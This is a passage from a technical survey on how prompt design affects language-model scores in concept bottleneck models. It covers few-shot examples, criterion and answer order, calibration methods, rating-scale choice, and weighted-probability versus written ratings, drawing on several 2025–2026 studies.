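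This questionnaire is also an extreme case because the prompt contains no evidence about how the imaginary person feels. The order of the answers should matter less for a review that discusses the menu.

### What scored examples do

Few-shot examples can shift a score towards the labels they show. Suppose a prompt contains five scored reviews, four labelled "low variety" and one labelled "wide variety". The repeated label can make "low variety" more probable for the next review, regardless of its content. This shift carries some useful information if most reviews in the dataset describe limited menus, but it is error if the mix of labels only reflects which examples the researcher happened to pick.

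In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), a study of GPT-3, Zhao and colleagues described this pull towards the majority label and another towards the label of the last example. Lu and colleagues showed in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022) that performance could depend heavily on the order of the same examples. Five examples have 120 possible orders, and a researcher normally uses one. To measure the three effects separately, we would change the proportion of labels, then shuffle a fixed set of examples, then compare orders that end in different labels.

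Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) show in *ABCD* that examples can strongly influence a model's answers when it has nothing else to go on. They made 1,000 multiple-choice questions out of random words and picked the "correct" answers at random, so accuracy should have been about 25%. The prompt included five similar questions with answers. In most tests, the correct answer to the new question had the same letter as the answers in the examples, so a model that repeated that letter would always be right. Some of the 13 open models had a median accuracy above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning explicitly mentioned the examples' answers.

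When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, median accuracy fell by 12.5 to 52 percentage points. It dropped close to 25% for several models but stayed around 50% for some. On real questions, the same change cut the variance in accuracy across answer positions to about a third on average. A concept question usually falls between these cases, since a review may say a lot about the menu or barely mention it.

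Larger models are less affected by answer order and examples, but some are still affected. With five standard examples in the prompt, the gap that Li, Li and colleagues measured between answer positions rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. It fell from 3.6 to 2.2 for GPT-5.2 and from 8.1 to 7.2 for DeepSeek-V4. Neither they nor Nowak and colleagues shuffled the examples while keeping their labels fixed, so these results are little help in judging how the order of the examples or the label of the last one affects current models.

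The content of an example matters too. Li, Dou and colleagues began their study after noticing that a single example of a 4-point answer shifted a model's scores for unrelated answers. They then tested adding a scored reference answer to the same question the model was grading. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, several models tended to give similar scores to the answers they were grading. A reference with the full 5 points changed 35–49% of scores, but generally brought them closer to human scores. Unlike an ordinary few-shot example, it showed the model a good answer to the same question.

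Examples can also make scores steadier. In tests by Xu and colleagues, adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the model's preference for particular positions by about a third. Someone scoring menu variety might include one clearly limited menu and one clearly varied one, but would still have to decide which to put last.

### Many concepts in one prompt

A bottleneck needs scores on many concepts for every text. Scoring 500 reviews on 30 concepts takes 15,000 calls if each call covers one concept and one review, but only 500 if each call covers all 30 concepts for a review. Some systems do combine concepts in one call. Butler and colleagues, for instance, put all ten of their yes/no questions in one prompt. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4o mini a text and a numbered list of questions,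 and ask for the answers in the same order. They train small models on these answers to score new texts, so any error caused by question order can end up in the finished system.

The risk comes from the way a model writes its reply. If it scores food quality first and menu variety second, the probability of the pair is

P(food, menu | text) = P(food | text) · P(menu | text, food)

When the model scores menu variety, its score for the food is already in the text. A 5 for the food could make a 5 for the menu more likely, much as a human rater's good impression of one quality can raise their scores for others.

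Xu and colleagues tested whether the order of criteria matters, using stories scored on six criteria and news summaries scored on four. They asked for all the scores in one reply, without explanations, and rotated the criteria through every position. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. The gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model and dataset, with a maximum of 0.80. Qwen3.5 9B's engagement scores for the stories were 0.52 points above their average when engagement came first and 0.25 below it when engagement came fourth.

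These shifts are substantial, and we would expect them if earlier answers influenced later ones. They don't prove that influence, because moving a criterion also changes where its description appears in the instructions, which alone could affect the score. A direct test would keep the order fixed, write the food score into the reply by hand, once as 1 and once as 5, and see whether the probabilities of the menu variety scores change. Xu and colleagues did not run this test or compare joint scoring with asking about each criterion separately.

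For a bottleneck, spillover between concepts is worse than random error, because if the menu score partly repeats the food score, the weight on menu variety partly reflects the food. Asking about one concept at a time keeps one answer from affecting another, though the review's overall tone may still affect them all. The Text Bottleneck Model asks about one concept at a time but puts several texts in each call, so the score for one review could affect the next.

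### Averaging over orders

The simplest correction is to ask the same question with the answers in several orders and average the results. For each order k, we look up the label that an answer carries in that order and record its probability. With m orders, the corrected probability is

P(answer) = (1/m) Σₖ P(label of the answer in order k)

In the two-answer example, the first two prompts give "low variety" probabilities of 43% and 79%. Their average is 61%, close to the 62% that the review alone would produce. Averaging nearly cancels both preferences, even though two prompts are not enough to tell them apart.

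Using every possible order takes 24 calls for four answers and 120 for five. Zheng and colleagues instead rotate the list, moving the first answer to the end each time, so four answers need only four calls for each to appear in every position once. If the model provides no probabilities, we can average the written scores or take a majority vote. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering from scientific papers, used only written replies and took a vote over three orders after its system chose D for 22 of 50 questions. The vote corrected four answers and changed no others, raising accuracy from 84% to 92%, but four answers are weak evidence.

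Xu and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly by comparing ten different orders with ten repeats of the usual one. Varying the order significantly improved the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and never significantly reduced it. Three orders gave 70% of the total gain and five gave 87%, while ten repeats of a single order gave only 8%. Randomly chosen orders did about as well as balanced ones. Averaging over the order of criteria also helped, but in only half of the combinations.

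Averaging over a few answer orders does not always remove position bias. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the answer in the same position up to 91.67% of the time. They removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt.

Reversing a five-point scale requires only two orders and keeps the scores in a sensible sequence, but 3 stays in the middle both times, so averaging the two results doesn't remove a preference for the middle position. Averaging also can't remove a general tendency towards high scores, because that tendency is tied to the score and not to its position. If the examples pull the model towards the words "low variety", and not towards a letter or position, averaging doesn't cancel that effect either.

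Zheng and colleagues reduce the number of calls with a method called PriDe. They rotate the answers for a small sample of questions, average the log probability of each letter over the rotations, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Because each answer appears under every letter, its content affects all letters about equally, and the result estimates the model's preference for each letter and its position. They ask every other question once and divide each letter's probability by that estimate. With four answers and a 5% sample, this takes 1.15 calls per question instead of 4. The method assumes that the preference is much the same for every text. Estimates from one subject worked fairly well on others, but accuracy could drop slightly when the subjects were very different.

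### Subtracting the answer to an empty text

Zhao and colleagues proposed a different correction in 2021, called content-free calibration. We keep the instructions and examples but replace the review with a meaningless placeholder, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each answer. Since there is no review, any preference for one answer must come from the model or the prompt. We then divide each answer's probability for the real review by its probability for the placeholder, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

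Suppose a review gets 45% for "low variety" and 55% for "wide variety", and replacing the review with "N/A" gives 30% and 70%. Dividing the first pair by the second gives 1.5 and 0.79, or 66% and 34% after rescaling, so the answer changes to "low variety". The correction needs only one extra call per concept, however many reviews there are, and it can remove bias from the examples that remains after averaging over orders. But it requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, and we have to repeat it whenever the prompt changes. Different meaningless texts can also give different corrections.

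The method works badly for some bottleneck questions because they have a correct answer even when the text is empty. The Text Bottleneck Model allows the answer "not applicable", which is correct for the text "N/A". Suppose the language model gives that answer 97% for the empty text and gives 1% to each of the other three. For a review that never mentions the menu, suppose it gives 90% to "not applicable", 6% to "low variety" and 2% to each of the others. The correction raises "low variety" to 55% and lowers "not applicable" to 8%, which changes a correct score of 0 to −1. Yes/no questions have the same problem, because the correct answer to "Does the text describe a varied menu?" is no for an empty text.

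For menu variety, we could leave the probabilities of "not applicable" and "uncertain" unchanged and correct only the balance between "low variety" and "wide variety", because an empty text gives no reason to prefer either of those two.

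## Does the rating scale change the score?

A concept question can also ask for a number. To score menu variety, a model might rate each review from 1 to 5, from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5. If these scales were like Celsius and Fahrenheit, the choice wouldn't matter, because a formula would convert any score on one into the matching score on another. The usual conversion is the normalized score, which runs from 0 at the bottom of a scale to 1 at the top. For a raw score r on a scale from a to b, it is

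z = (r − a) / (b − a)

Language models often give the same text different scores on different rating scales, even after the scores are normalized. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, a 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a +2.5 on a scale from −5 to +5 all normalize to 0.75. The evidence comes from text scoring and from models that judge other models' answers, not from complete bottleneck models.

### Sixteen scales for the same texts

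In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five language models score the same texts on 16 scales. The scales differ in format, range and sign. Continuous scales allow decimals, while ordinal scales allow only whole numbers. The range is 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Signed scales are centered on 0, while unsigned scales have no negative numbers. An 11-point scale, for example, runs from −5 to +5 if signed and from 0 to 10 if unsigned.

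The five models scored 1,700 sentences from US news articles for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. All were current smaller, cheaper models, such as GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and ran at their lowest reasoning level.

Jo and colleagues compared only scales that differ in a single element. There are 40 such pairs: 8 that differ in format, 24 in range and 8 in sign. For each pair of scales s and t, they calculated two measures over the N texts. Numerical sensitivity is the average distance between a text's two normalized scores:

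SS_MAE(s, t) = (1/N) Σᵢ |zᵢ,ₛ − zᵢ,ₜ|

Semantic sensitivity is the share of texts whose interpretation changes. Scores below 1/3 count as low, scores above 2/3 as high, and the rest as middle. If g(z) is the category of a score z, then

SS_switch(s, t) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[g(zᵢ,ₛ) ≠ g(zᵢ,ₜ)]

The size of a change in score doesn't always show whether the category changed. A toxicity score that rises from 0.30 to 0.36 barely changes, but the comment goes from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". A rise from 0.70 to 0.95 is much larger, yet the comment stays in the top category.

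| Element changed | Average change in normalized score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

*Averages over all tasks, models and prompts.*

One change to the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the scale's length and put about a fifth of the texts in a different category.

Some of this is only rounding. A 3-point ordinal scale allows only the normalized scores 0, 0.5 and 1. If a model's continuous scores were spread evenly and it always rounded them correctly, moving to the 3-point scale would still change scores by 0.125 on average. One text in six would also change category, because a score such as 0.30 rounds up to 0.5. Jo and colleagues measured a change of 0.146 between these two formats, not much more than 0.125.

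On 21-point scales, though, the same calculation gives a change of only 0.0125, with fewer than 2% of texts changing category. The measured change was 0.078, and 18% to 20% of texts changed category, as at every other scale length. Rounding therefore explains little of the change on long scales.

Chance probably explains some of the difference between scales. The three open models ran at a temperature of 1, and Jo and colleagues did not score the texts twice on the same scale, which would have shown how much the scores vary by chance. The averages in the table are therefore best read as upper estimates of the effect of the scale itself.

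### Why toxicity reacts to negative numbers

A single change to the scale moved 8–10% of texts to a different category for sentiment and 13–15% for political leaning, but 29–40% for toxicity. For toxicity, changing the sign had the largest effect.

Jo and colleagues suggest that this is because toxicity is unipolar, which means it runs from absent to strong. Sentiment and political leaning are bipolar, with a neutral point between two opposite poles. On a scale from −5 to +5, a neutral film review belongs at 0. A harmless comment belongs at −5, the bottom of the scale, even though 0 usually means "none".

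Suppose a model always uses 0 to mean "not toxic" and rates a comment as 40% of the way from there to extremely toxic. On a scale from 0 to 10, it gives the comment a 4, which normalizes to 0.4. On a scale from −5 to +5, it gives the comment a +2, which normalizes to 0.7. The comment appears more toxic on the second scale, although the model's assessment is the same.

The distribution of the scores fits this explanation. The models put 47–52% of comments in the top category on the continuous signed scales, compared with 12–22% on the continuous unsigned scales. The prompt told them to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity, but this instruction was not enough to override the usual meaning of 0.

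Jo and colleagues caution that toxicity was their only unipolar concept, so they cannot rule out other differences between the tasks. Their results lend this caution some support, because toxicity was also the most sensitive concept when only the format or the range changed, with at least 29% of comments changing category. Both scales in each of those comparisons had the same sign, so negative numbers cannot fully explain toxicity's sensitivity.

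People show a similar effect. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, reported a survey that asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. All of them saw the same endpoint labels, "not at all successful" and "extremely successful". On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% chose 5 or lower, but on a scale from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent numbers, 0 or lower. Schwarz and colleagues argue that people use the numbers to interpret the labels, so "not at all successful" suggests the absence of success when paired with 0 and outright failure when paired with −5.

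The effect doesn't always go in that direction. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) compared the same two sets of numbers in a survey about the effects of climate change in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, with endpoints labelled "extremely negative" and "extremely positive". The scale with negative numbers produced lower scores. On the question about people in the world, 82% of respondents chose a number below the midpoint on that scale, compared with 71% on the scale without negative numbers. A researcher therefore can't correct for the use of negative numbers by subtracting a fixed amount.

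Jo and colleagues and Schwarz and colleagues both recommend scales that start at 0 for unipolar concepts. Many concepts in a bottleneck aren't clearly unipolar. Menu variety, for example, could run from no variety to a great deal, or from "disappointingly limited" to "impressively varied". The choice of scale matters most for a review that never mentions the menu. On a scale from −5 to +5, the natural score for that review is 0. On a scale from 0 to 10, the model could reasonably give a 0, because the review describes no variety, or a 5, because it gives no evidence either way.

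### Why rubrics didn't help

If models used scales inconsistently because the concept was too vague, a more detailed definition should make their scores more consistent. To test this, Jo and colleagues ran every scale with two prompts. One asked only for a score. The other added a rubric that broke the concept into parts and described low, medium and high scores for each. For toxicity, the parts were hate and harassment, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. The model scored each part before giving a final score for the whole text.

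The rubric made almost no difference to sensitivity, which changed by at most 0.007 on either measure for each of the three elements. Semantic sensitivity rose slightly for sentiment and political leaning and fell slightly for toxicity.

This suggests that much of the problem arises when the model turns its assessment into a number, rather than in the assessment itself. By contrast, clarifying an ambiguous definition removed much of the instability caused by wording. However, the model had to score every part of the rubric on the same scale as the final score, so it could have misread the scale at each part as well. A rubric that asked for descriptions in words, and for a number only at the end, would have tested this explanation better.

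Jo and colleagues also calculated which factors made the scores more or less sensitive. For each measure, they had 1,200 estimates, one for every combination of three tasks, two prompts, five models and 40 pairs of scales. They then used a variance decomposition to estimate how much of the variation among these estimates was due to each factor.

| Factor | Numerical sensitivity | Semantic sensitivity |
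|---|---|---|
| Scale design | 40.3% | 8.9% |
| Task (the concept scored) | 29.7% | 58.9% |
| Combination of scale design and task | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Model | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Rubric or no rubric | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| All other combinations | 11.6% | 14.9% |

*Share of the variation in each measure.*

These percentages are shares of the variation in sensitivity to the scale. The model accounted for 2.6% of that variation, so the five models were about equally sensitive, though their scores may still have differed.

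How far a score moves depends mainly on which scales we compare, but how likely it is to change category depends mainly on the concept. A likely reason is that scores for some concepts lie farther from the category boundaries. Most film reviews, for example, were clearly positive or negative, so their scores could move without crossing a boundary.

More reasoning helped only a little. When the three open models ran at their highest reasoning level instead of their lowest, changing the sign recategorized 2.6 percentage points fewer texts and changing the format 1.1 points fewer. Changing the range showed no clear improvement on average, and for Qwen3.8 27B the share of texts it recategorized rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

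### Agreement between scales and with people

Scores on two scales can rank texts in the same order and still disagree about every text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures agreement on the scores themselves. For n texts scored on two scales, it is

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + MS_E + (2/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

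Each MS is a mean square, a measure of variation. MS_I measures the differences between texts, MS_R measures the average difference between the scales, and MS_E measures the remaining variation.

Suppose three reviews have normalized scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on one scale and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on another. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the constant gap of 0.2 doesn't affect it. The mean squares are 0.08 for texts, 0.06 for scales and 0 for the remainder, which gives an ICC of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04) = 0.67.

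Li, Zhao and colleagues had six models score texts on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with decimals allowed on all three. Agreement between the scales was high for relatively well-defined tasks, such as judging how similar two sentences are in meaning. It dropped substantially when the models rated the quality of summaries and conversations, especially for weaker models.

The high-agreement group also included ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, although toxicity was the least stable concept in Jo and colleagues' study. The difference may be partly because all three scales started at 0, so a harmless statement got the lowest score on each. The two studies also used different texts and measures of agreement.

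Li, Zhao and colleagues then asked 12 graduate students to rate 150 of the texts on all three scales. Averaged over the tasks, the models' scores agreed best with the students' on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale. This is a reason to start with a short scale, but not a general rule, because the best scale differed between tasks and each task contributed only 25 texts.

No single scale length matched the human labels best in Jo and colleagues' tests either. For sentiment, scores on the 3-point ordinal scales had the lowest correlations with human ratings, at 0.87–0.90, while the best scales reached 0.95. A 3-point scale can't separate a mildly positive review from an enthusiastic one, so some loss is unavoidable. For political leaning, short scales did better. Average macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each category equal weight, fell from 0.58 on 3-point ordinal scales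 to 0.48 on 21-point ones. But each sentence was labelled with the leaning of the outlet that published it, and a partisan outlet can publish neutral sentences.

### Odd boundaries

A scale's endpoints can matter more than its length. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that judge other models' answers. These judges assess how correct, complete and good an answer is, which is a different task from scoring concepts in a text. The main judge, GPT-5-mini, scored the same answers on 13 scales at a temperature of zero. Some scales were ordinary, such as 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and others were deliberately strange, such as 0.74 to 1.48.

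Kim and colleagues converted all scores to a 0-to-100 range and compared the scores from 12 scales with those from a 0-to-5 scale. Across the 12 scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The scale from 0.74 to 1.48 had the highest rate of disagreement, at 24.0%.

The rates were usually lower for ordinary scales. Moving from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale changed scores by more than 10 points in 4.8% of cases for mathematics answers and 20.0% of cases for how well an answer followed detailed instructions. Scores were generally less stable on tasks that call for more judgment, where disagreement averaged 19.9%, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

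A scale from −5 to +5 had little effect on average scores here, though it had a larger effect on toxicity scores. One likely reason is that the judge gave most answers the top score, which has the same normalized value whether or not the scale includes negative numbers.

The largest effects came from a test that compared scores on narrow ranges with scores on the 0-to-100 scale. When the range ended in a round number, such as 3 to 4 or 6 to 7, between 14% and 16% of scores differed by more than 10 points. The rate was 59.2% for 3.7 to 4.7 and 81.5% for 6.2 to 7.2.

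On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score to 78.9% of answers. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most frequent score was 7.0, given to 58.5% of answers, which normalizes to (7.0 − 6.2) / 1.0 = 0.8. On the scale from 3.7 to 4.7, its most frequent score was 4.6, which normalizes to 0.9. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated familiar numbers near the top of the scale as full marks. Because each of these two scales spans only one point, a raw score just 0.1 or 0.2 below the maximum loses 10% or 20% of the range. Heaping, the concentration of ratings on a few favoured numbers, also occurs on ordinary scales, but there the maximum is usually one of those numbers.

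Some unusual boundaries have little effect on the scores. On the 1.3–2.04 scale, the judge often gave a 2.0, but this is close to the maximum, with a normalized value of 0.95, and only 12.1% of scores differed by more than 10 points. Widening the range also reduced disagreement, from 16.0% on the 0.74–1.48 scale to 9.6% on the 0.74–15.74 scale.

Nobody would score menu variety on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, so these figures are a poor guide to the error to expect in a real bottleneck. But they show that the model doesn't work out a position between two endpoints and then calculate the matching number.

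### Larger judges and two fixes

Kim and colleagues compared 17 judges on science and mathematics questions, using the 0-to-5 scale and the scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Scores on the two scales differed by more than 10 points in 12.7% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Within a model family, the larger version usually used the scale more consistently, but size alone does not reliably predict consistency. Disagreement fell from 51.1% to 16.7% between the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS, and from 88.0% to 51.6% between the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. But it rose slightly with size in Qwen3, from 15.7% to 21.0%, and was still 94.0% in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

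Disagreement also depends on the language of the instructions. When GPT-5-mini judged English answers to programming tasks on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, disagreement rose from 19.4% with English instructions to 47.4% with Korean ones.

Kim and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. One listed every permitted score, for example 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum to a perfect answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and a score in between to the rest.

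| Task | Range only | List of permitted scores | Maximum explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| Programming | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| Following instructions | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Open-ended requests | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

*Scores on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2 that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale.*

Explaining the maximum worked far better than listing the numbers. Even with 7.2 on the list, the judge gave it to only 3.0% of the answers to open-ended requests. The explanation nearly solved the problem for mathematics, where "perfect" has a clear meaning, but most of the problem remained for open-ended requests, where it doesn't. Scoring concepts is more like scoring answers to open-ended requests. The toxicity results also suggest that an explanation isn't always enough, because many models still seem to have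 used 0 instead of the lowest score, even though they were given an explanation of it.

GPT-5-mini scored the answers of eight models on six scales, and their average scores ranked them in the same order on every scale. This held even though the scale from 0.74 to 1.48 lowered scores for open-ended requests by 9.8 points on average. The result is somewhat reassuring for someone who only wants to know which model is best, but a bottleneck makes each prediction from the scores of one text, where changes don't average out.

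### From words to numbers

The Text Bottleneck Model avoids several of these problems because GPT-4 answers in words. The measurement prompts that Ludan and colleagues published don't include the mapping from answers to numbers, so negative numbers and odd boundaries can't influence the answer. The answers are converted to numbers afterwards, and the choice of numbers has its own effects.

The map for menu variety assigns 0 to both "uncertain" and "not applicable", so a review with mixed comments on the menu gets the same score as one that never mentions it.

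Suppose GPT-4 answers the menu question correctly for all 100 restaurant reviews in a dataset. For simplicity, also suppose that every "uncertain" review is mixed and that the prediction layer uses only the menu score.

| Answer | Reviews | Score | Average stars | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide variety | 30 | +1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Low variety | 20 | −1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Uncertain (mixed) | 10 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
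| Not applicable (silent) | 40 | 0 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

In this invented dataset, customers who don't mention the menu are mostly satisfied, and customers with mixed feelings about it are not. The map gives all 50 of these reviews the same menu score, so no prediction layer could recover the difference from that score.

The map also fixes the distances between the answers. A linear layer has to place a 0 halfway between a −1 and a +1, whatever the data. The best single prediction for the 50 reviews with a 0 would be their average, 3.96 stars, but the regression gives 3.8 because its predictions for the three scores must lie on a straight line. The same constraint applies to the yes/no questions with an added "unknown" answer worth 0.5.

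One remedy is to keep the direction and add a second number for each concept, which is 1 if the text doesn't mention the concept and 0 if it does. In the example, the prediction for reviews that don't mention the concept then becomes 4.1, which is correct, and the prediction for mixed reviews falls to 3.6. However, every concept now needs a second weight. With 30 concepts, that would mean estimating 60 weights from 250 training texts, and the explanation would be longer.

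The second number is only as accurate as the answers it is based on, and the prompts in Ludan and colleagues blur the distinction between "uncertain" and "not applicable". The answer guide for build quality lists reviews that don't mention it under both. In the worked example that GPT-4 sees, a customer complains that a product worked badly but says nothing about how it was made, and the answer provided is "uncertain". GPT-4 could therefore switch between the two answers for the same review. This doesn't affect the score now because both answers become 0, but it would if they were given different numbers.

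GPT-4 also writes the map from answers to scores when it proposes a concept, and the examples it learns from are inconsistent. For explicit language in a social media post, "explicit" is worth 2, "strong" 1, "uncertain" 0 and "non-explicit" −1. This puts a unipolar concept on a signed scale, and the step from "non-explicit" to "strong" is twice as large as the step from "strong" to "explicit", for no stated reason. For "Extremely generous offer", a concept meant for detecting scam emails, an extremely generous offer is worth 1, no offer −1 and an ordinary offer −2, so an email with an ordinary offer scores as less generous than an email with no offer. The order makes sense only as a measure of how innocent the email looks, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

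Image classifiers have a similar problem with zeros. Concept bottleneck models for images often learn from concept labels supplied by another model, which may check only some of the concepts for each picture. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares counting every unchecked concept as absent with leaving it out of the training objective. With a vocabulary of 4,751 concepts, the two methods reached almost the same accuracy, 81.9% and 81.4% respectively. But removing the unchecked concepts from the finished models raised the first model's accuracy to 86.5% and slightly lowered the second's, to 80.9%. Training on false zeros apparently gave the first model concept scores that made its predictions less accurate. The paper recommends treating unchecked concepts as unknown, although this did not improve overall accuracy.

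## Is a written rating or a token probability the better score?

The written rating is the score a model states in its reply, while a token-probability score is calculated from the probabilities of all the permitted answers. If a model rates a review 2 out of 5 for menu variety, the written rating is 2 whether the model gave 2 nearly all the probability or gave 3 almost as much, but the token-probability score differs between those cases.

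The evidence comes from text annotation and from models that judge answers or conversations. None comes from a complete bottleneck model, although one system is nearly one.

### The weighted mean

For a rating scale, the usual token-probability score is a weighted mean. We multiply each permitted rating r by its probability P(r), add up the products, and divide by the total probability of the permitted ratings:

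score = Σᵣ r · P(r) / Σᵣ P(r)

The division is there because the model always gives some probability to other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Top rating | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2 | 2.35 |
| Paraphrase | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 3 | 2.58 |

*Invented probabilities for the menu variety of one review.*

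The probabilities in each row add up to 0.98. For the original question, the ratings multiplied by their probabilities add up to 0.10 + 1.10 + 0.75 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 2.30, so the weighted mean is 2.30 / 0.98 = 2.35. At temperature zero the model writes the most probable rating, so the paraphrase moves the written rating from 2 to 3, a quarter of the scale, but moves the weighted mean by only 0.23.

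The top rating is sometimes steadier than the mean. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of a 2 from 90% to 70% and raises that of a 3 from 10% to 30%, the mean rises by 0.2 while the top rating stays at 2. Over a whole dataset, the two can change by about the same amount on average. If the reviews' means start out evenly spread between 2 and 3, and a paraphrase moves 10 percentage points of probability from 2 to 3 for every review, every mean rises by 0.1. The top rating rises by a full point for about a tenth of the reviews and stays the same for the rest, so its average rise is also about 0.1.

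A bottleneck handles a uniform shift in scores much better than a full-point jump in a tenth of the reviews, because its prediction layer can adjust only to the shift.

### The probability of "yes"

A yes/no question has a simpler version of the same formula:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The probability of each answer is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that express it, such as "yes", "Yes" and "YES". If the yes tokens add up to 0.62 and the no tokens to 0.34, the score is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.34) = 0.65.

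Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, compared written verdicts with the probability of "yes" in three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models solved mathematics problems from two benchmarks and then judged whether their own solutions were correct. Gulati and Wunder measured how often each score ranked a correct solution above a wrong one, counting a tie as half. The result was 52% to 70% for the written verdicts and 70% to 87% for the probability of "yes", depending on the model and benchmark. A written yes or no produces many ties, and in most of them the probability was higher for the correct solution.

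Deciding which tokens count as "no" takes some care. In the vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of the three models, 765 tokens begin with "no", including "not" and "November". Counting only exact matches instead of all 765 changed the results by at most about 0.1 percentage points, because the model gave the extra tokens so little probability.

### Conditions for using the probabilities

Dividing by the total probability of the permitted ratings can hide the fact that the model was unlikely to write a rating next. The weighted mean describes nearly everything the model might write next if the ratings total 0.98, but the formula still returns a normal-looking number if they total 0.05 because the model was about to begin a sentence with "Based on the review". Reading option probabilities in this way made Gemma 2 look so unstable in the test by Hua and colleagues. The total is therefore worth storing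 next to the score. If the prompt also allows "not applicable", the probability of that answer needs its own column, since a mean over the ratings alone would ignore it.

Two-digit ratings cause a different error in models that write 10 as two tokens, "1" and then "0". On a scale from 1 to 10, the probability of the first token "1" then includes both a rating of 1 and a rating of 10. If a model splits its probability evenly between 9 and 10, the correct mean is 9.5, but software that reads only the first token calculates (9 + 1) / 2 = 5. We can separate 1 from 10 by checking how probable "0" is after "1", or avoid the problem with a scale that ends at 9.

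Written reasoning changes what the probabilities measure, because the rating's probabilities then depend on the reasoning, which usually points to one answer. Many current models reason before they answer, and the Text Bottleneck Model has GPT-4 extract passages first. Suppose half of all runs conclude that a menu is limited and give a 2 with 98% probability, while the other half conclude that it is adequate and give a 3 with 98% probability. Any single run has a weighted mean close to 2 or 3, although the average over runs is 2.5. Finding that average requires repeated runs, and averaging their written ratings would give almost the same result.

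In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of asking for an explanation of up to 40 words before the rating. They had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, rate what 1,416 European companies reported about their emissions targets, and used the weighted mean on a scale from 1 to 5. They then measured how well the scores separated companies on an official list of climate leaders from the rest, with 0 meaning identical distributions and 1 meaning no overlap. Asking for the explanation lowered the separation from 0.44 to 0.39. That is a small loss in one experiment, and it doesn't mean that reasoning makes the ratings themselves worse in general.

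Weighting changes little when the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer. With 98% on 2 and 2% on 3, the mean is 2.02. If a paraphrase reverses those figures, the mean rises to 2.98, almost as large a change as the written rating's move from 2 to 3. Most weighted scores in the climate study were close to whole numbers. In Gulati and Wunder's tests, between 68% and 96% of the yes probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1.

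Probabilities this close to 0 or 1 can still put texts in a useful order. For Qwen 2.5 on the easier benchmark, 1,260 of 1,319 scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, and a correct solution still outscored a wrong one 87% of the time. But the difference between 0.990 and 0.999 barely changes the output of a linear prediction layer. Converting each probability p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), turns these two scores into 4.6 and 6.9, a difference that a linear layer can use. The conversion also magnifies meaningless differences, such as small variations in probability between runs.

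### Heaping

Models that write ratings rarely use the whole scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), five open models rated political texts from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. This clustering on a few values, called heaping, is especially likely on fine scales such as 0 to 100, where models tend to choose multiples of 5 or 10.

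The training text is a likely cause of ratings clustering on certain numbers. In Dolma, a large open collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about 1 million times each. Ratings don't cluster in the same way for every model, so agreement between models was moderate at best, even within one model family.

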